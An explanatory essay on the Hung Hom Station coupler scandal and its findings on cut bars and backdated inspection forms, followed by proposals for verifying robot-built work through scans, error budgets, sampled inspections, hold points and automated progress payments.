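MTR Corporation (MTRCL) managed the extension of Hung Hom Station for the Hong Kong government, and Leighton Contractors (Asia) built it. The extension's core is an underground concrete box with two large slabs, one above the other. Threaded sleeves called couplers join many of its steel bars end to end. In May 2018, about 18 months after Leighton finished the box, newspapers reported that workers had cut the threads off bars so that the bars only appeared to be screwed into the couplers. The government appointed a two-member commission to investigate.

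*Final Report of Commission of Inquiry into the Construction Works* (Hartmann and Hansford, 2020) concluded that employees of the steel-fixing subcontractor had cut at most 2 to 3 percent of the threaded bars. The commission found no evidence that their employer had authorised the cutting.

A task force broke open the concrete at randomly selected places and used ultrasound to measure how far each bar went into its coupler. Of 183 valid samples, 48 were defective. Ten of those bars were cut, unconnected or both. The other 38 were screwed in but not far enough, so a search for cut bars alone would have missed them.

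A bar had to go at least 40 mm into its coupler. The ultrasonic gauge was accurate to 3 mm, so the task force accepted readings of 37 mm or more. This is the opposite of a guard band, because it allows for measurement error in the builder's favor. If the gauge was as likely to read high as low, a bar that read 37 mm was probably too short. The task force was much stricter about bars that failed, and treated them as contributing no strength.

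About 26 percent of the samples were defective, but a sample of this size could understate the true rate. To allow for that at 95 percent confidence, the task force assumed that the connections had lost 36.6 percent of their strength in the upper slab and 33.2 percent in the lower one. It recommended remedial work, including adding bars and thickening parts of the slabs.

The experts disagreed about whether the station needed the remedial work. Three of the four structural engineers considered the box safe as it stood and thought the statistical analysis too conservative. The fourth, whom the government had called, held that safety in Hong Kong depends on meeting the building code. All four agreed the box would be safe after the work, and the commission accepted this. It also found poor workmanship, lax supervision and management "below the standards of reasonable competence".

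Yau and Tsang reported in the South China Morning Post that a team of government-appointed experts later gave a somewhat worse estimate, with 700 bars (3.3 percent) shortened and 8.9 percent of couplers unconnected.

### Missing and backdated forms

The contract required a signed inspection form at two hold points, one after the workers fixed the steel and another just before the pour. In the tunnels and train sidings next to the station, more than half of these forms were missing.

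| Area | Forms required | Forms found | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| North approach tunnels | 123 | 34 | 28% |
| South approach tunnels | 86 | 50 | 58% |
| Train sidings | 1,270 | 631 | 50% |
| Total | 1,479 | 715 | 48% |

Some inspections took place even though the form was missing. Leighton's engineers would message or phone their MTRCL counterparts to say that the steel was ready, and MTRCL's staff would inspect it to avoid delaying the work. The form was supposed to follow. One engineer complained that the forms were hard to correct and that he needed a three-colour photocopier to print them. The commission heard that photographs, site diaries and WhatsApp messages could confirm nearly all the important inspections in the tunnels, though not in the sidings. It accepted that the process was cumbersome, but it did not accept that the engineers had no time for it.

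Four joints in the north tunnels had no forms for their original construction. Three of these joints connected Leighton's work to that of another contractor, whose couplers had tapered threads, but Leighton ordered bars with parallel threads. The two companies had held more than 20 meetings about the boundary between their contracts, but the engineer who ordered the bars attended none of them. The steel fixers said the bars would screw in only two or three threads. Water was seeping through one joint within about two weeks of completion, and Leighton later had to break out concrete and repair the connections.

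In June 2018 MTRCL told the government that about 23,500 couplers connected the upper slab to the walls, and that the inspection records showed no anomalies. But Leighton had cut down the top of one wall and replaced its couplers with continuous bars, so the real number was much lower. To fill the gap in its records, MTRCL's staff had compiled checklists from photographs and other secondary evidence, and these confirmed the correct installation of couplers that didn't exist. Yau reported in the South China Morning Post that the project's construction manager admitted his team had compiled the checklist that June and dated it February 2017. (A note on the forms did say they were retrospective. Leighton's similar forms had no such note.)

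### What would change with a robot's records

A robot would probably have filed all 1,479 forms on time, but they could still have been wrong about the missing couplers if its software had filled them in from the drawings. Construction robots already rely on their plans in this way. *CAST* (2026), a planning method for robots that nail together columns and beams, assumes that the robots have placed each new column "where intended". That assumption may be good enough for avoiding collisions, but it isn't an as-built record.

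Every entry for a coupler should therefore include the drawing version and measurements such as the number of turns and the depth by ultrasound. At the mismatched joints, a robot that counted turns would have stopped after two or three turns. The client's software should also compare the number of couplers in the photographs with the number on the drawing. If the operator registers the record with an outside log before the pour, nobody can create it a year later and pass it off as the original.

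Better inspection forms don't prevent a crew from pouring concrete without approval. MTRCL has since moved its forms to an online platform, which eliminates photocopying but doesn't reduce the pressure to keep working. The concrete supplier should refuse to start the pump without a signed release for that particular pour.

Somebody outside the building companies should also hold a copy of the photographs. The head of the subcontractor that reported the cutting told the commission that he had destroyed his company's photo archive at Leighton's request. Leighton denied asking him to. Either way, the commission lost a potentially important source of evidence.

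### From a laser scan to a decision

Once the forms come off, a scan can show whether the wall is in the right place. The comparison has four steps.

1. Capture. A laser scanner on a tripod records hundreds of thousands of points per second, with millimetre-level accuracy according to *Agent2BIM* (2026). Photographs are cheaper but generally less accurate, and they have no scale unless they include control points, which are marks at known positions. A scale error of 1 percent makes a 5-metre wall 50 mm too long.
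2. Alignment. Software puts the scan and the building model (the digital version of the design) in the same coordinates.
3. Deviation map. The software calculates the distance from each scanned point to the designed surface and colours the wall accordingly.
4. Decision. Somebody compares the deviations with the tolerance, allowing for measurement error.

Alignment is the easiest step to get wrong. Many programs shift the scan until it fits the model as closely as possible. If the whole wall is 15 mm too far east, this shift removes most or all of the error from the map. The surveyor should instead align the scan to control points that don't depend on the wall.

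The client also needs the right to use the model. *Industrial3D* (2026), a collection of scans from water-treatment plants, postpones comparing the scans with the design models because third parties own the models and have not yet approved access. The model may also be out of date, as Hung Hom's drawings were.

*From Point Clouds to Engineering Models* (2026) includes a checklist for AI agents that turn scans into models, and most of it would suit an acceptance report. It calls for estimating the scan's noise before choosing a tolerance, reporting the median and 95th-percentile deviations, explaining any clusters of points that don't match the model, and marking surfaces the scanner couldn't see. The report still needs a map of the deviations, because the median and 95th percentile won't reveal a 15 mm bulge across 4 percent of a wall that is otherwise nearly perfect.

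The pattern on the map can also suggest where an error came from. *When to Trust the BIM* (2026) describes earlier research that used such patterns to distinguish data collection errors from processing or modelling errors.

### An error budget for the scan

Suppose the wall's surface may be at most 10 mm from its designed position. The standard errors are 3 mm for the scanner, 2 mm for the alignment and 2 mm for the control points. If they are independent, they combine to

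$$u = \sqrt{3^2 + 2^2 + 2^2} \approx 4.1 \text{ mm}$$

With a guard band of twice that, or about 8.2 mm, the client can accept only readings within about 1.8 mm of the design. (The narrower ISO default would leave about 3.2 mm.)

This rule would work very badly for an accurate robot. If the robot's placement errors have a standard deviation of 2 mm, practically every point on the wall is within the tolerance, but the client would reject about 70 percent of those points. A better scanner would help only to a limited extent.

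| Measurement | Combined standard error | Readings accepted up to |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 4.1 mm | 1.8 mm |
| Scanner error reduced to 1 mm | 3.0 mm | 4.0 mm |
| Scanner error eliminated by averaging many points | 2.8 mm | 4.3 mm |
| Surveying instrument with a 1 mm error, using the same control points | 2.2 mm | 5.5 mm |
| All three errors reduced to 1 mm | 1.7 mm | 6.5 mm |

Averaging can't remove an alignment error, because the error affects every point in the same way. The client could use the scan to look for bulges and missing parts, then have a surveyor measure selected points with the more accurate instrument. That would reduce the rejected share to about 7 percent.

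### How accurately robots build

In *Towards Autonomous Bricklaying Using Boston Dynamics Spot*, Sorensen, vom Hofe and Fitzek (2026) had a four-legged robot build the same curved wall ten times from 14 wooden blocks, without mortar. They report mean position errors below 10 mm but a root-mean-square error, which gives more weight to large errors, of 27.72 mm. They attribute the difference to occasional outliers in the higher layers. At least one block must have been 27.72 mm or more out of place. A client who set a tolerance only for the average error could accept a wall with a few badly placed blocks, so the tolerance should apply to every block.

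All ten walls counted as successful, but a wall failed only if it collapsed. An overhead camera measured horizontal position and rotation. A client would want to measure height and tilt, but Sorensen and colleagues didn't analyse them because they reasoned that errors in either would indicate an unsuccessful build.

Heavier machines can be more accurate. Sorensen and colleagues cite an earlier 1.4-tonne tracked robot whose largest error over 1,600 bricks was 7 mm. All of those bricks would meet a 10 mm tolerance, but the scan in the error budget couldn't confirm this for the bricks with the largest errors.

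Small errors can also add up. The robot in *Learning to Build* (2026), which stacks blocks without a predefined plan, completed 80 percent of its real-world tasks. One structure failed partly because placement errors accumulated, and the sources of those errors included an uneven table and imperfect calibration. When a robot builds in layers, its work should therefore be measured during construction, while it can still correct the next layer.

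### What the surface doesn't show

A wall can be within a millimetre of its designed position and contain no steel. A surface scan doesn't measure the strength of the concrete, the depth of a weld or the bond between mortar and brick. At Hung Hom, investigators found honeycombing (voids in the concrete) up to 350 mm deep. A scan may detect the opening of such a void but not how far it extends.

Laboratories usually test concrete's strength by crushing small samples from the same batch. The samples from Hung Hom's tunnels and sidings gave satisfactory results, but they couldn't have revealed the mismatched bars. The client needs the strength tests, the scan and the inspections from before the pour, because each detects faults that the others miss.

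### Paying for progress automatically

*Construction Payment Automation Using Blockchain-Enabled Smart Contracts and Reality Capture Technologies* (Hamledari and Fischer, 2020) connected robotic site surveys directly to payments through a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that releases money when its conditions are met. Hamledari and Fischer tested it on two commercial building sites.

| | Ontario | California |
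|---|---|---|
| Survey | Drone with a camera | Ground robot with a laser scanner |
| Work covered | Partitions on one floor | Partitions, plumbing and ventilation on four floors |
| Subcontractors | 4 | 3 |
| Payment cycles | 2 | 5 |
| Who assessed progress | The researchers' software | An outside company |
| Accuracy of the assessment | 95% | Unknown |
| Accuracy of the payments | 100% | 100% |

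After each survey, somebody uploaded the progress data to a shared store, and a project participant's computer sent the valuation to the smart contract. The contract checked that the message was in the right format and came from a known participant, then paid the subcontractors. It also transferred their liens, which are claims on the property for unpaid work. The payments took place on a test network.

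The 100 percent figure means that the contract paid the right subcontractor the amount in the valuation, whether or not the valuation was right. In Ontario the software misjudged 5 percent of the building elements, for instance by classifying a painted partition as merely plastered, and payments for them came too early or too late. In California the outside company didn't check its results on site or publish its accuracy, and Hamledari and Fischer believe its process involved a lot of human work.

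The contract also did not verify the survey data. The general contractor deployed the robots, and people copied the data from the memory cards by hand. The shared store identified each file by its digest, so nobody could replace a file unnoticed after the upload, but anyone who handled the card could have altered the file before then. The system paid for progress rather than quality, so a subcontractor could get full payment for a finished partition with bad plumbing behind it.

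Hamledari and Fischer argue that errors affect only the timing of payments, because no element can count as more than 100 percent complete and later payments make up the difference. That holds if the subcontractor finishes the job. If it receives $50,000 too early and goes bankrupt the following week, the owner may never recover the money. But they cite an average wait for payment of around three months under the existing system, which their approach could reduce to days. A reasonable compromise would be to pay part of the price automatically after the scan and the rest when the inspections and strength tests are complete.

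### A plan for one wall

Suppose a robot builds a reinforced concrete basement wall. It fixes the steel, sets up the forms and places the concrete. The client hires a surveyor and an independent inspector, and the operator has no say in choosing them.

| Hold point | Who measures | Who may see the data | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the steel: drawing version, position of the foundation | Surveyor | Client, designer, operator | Designer for the drawing; surveyor for the position |
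| Before the forms close: bars and couplers | Robot records every connection; inspector tests a random sample | Client, designer, operator, inspector | Inspector |
| Before the pour: forms, pipes, loose debris | Robot scans; inspector visits | The same | Inspector |
| After the forms come off: position and surface | Surveyor | The same, plus the surveyor; the payer sees the result | Surveyor |
| Before the soil goes back: waterproofing | Inspector | Client, operator, insurer | Inspector |
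| Final acceptance: concrete strength, complete records | Accredited laboratory | Client, designer, operator, insurer; the payer sees the result | Client's engineer |

Each signature covers one wall, one drawing version and the digests of the measurements. If anyone moves a bar after the inspector has signed, for example to fit a pipe, the release lapses and the inspector must inspect the wall again. The robot's cameras should keep recording the steel until the forms close, so that no such change goes unnoticed.

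The inspector can catch a problem as common as the one at Hung Hom by testing a small number of couplers. If 26 percent are defective, a random sample of 10 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one. If only 3 percent are defective, the same chance requires a sample of about 99. The inspector can also use the robot's record of every connection to add any coupler with an unusual number of turns to the random sample.

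The contract should also say what happens when the inspector is late, since delays weakened the system at Hung Hom. The client could have four hours to send someone and pay for the robot's idle time after that, but the hold point stays in force until the inspector signs. If the operator pours before then, the condition counts as "not shown", and the operator pays to open up the wall at places the inspector chooses.
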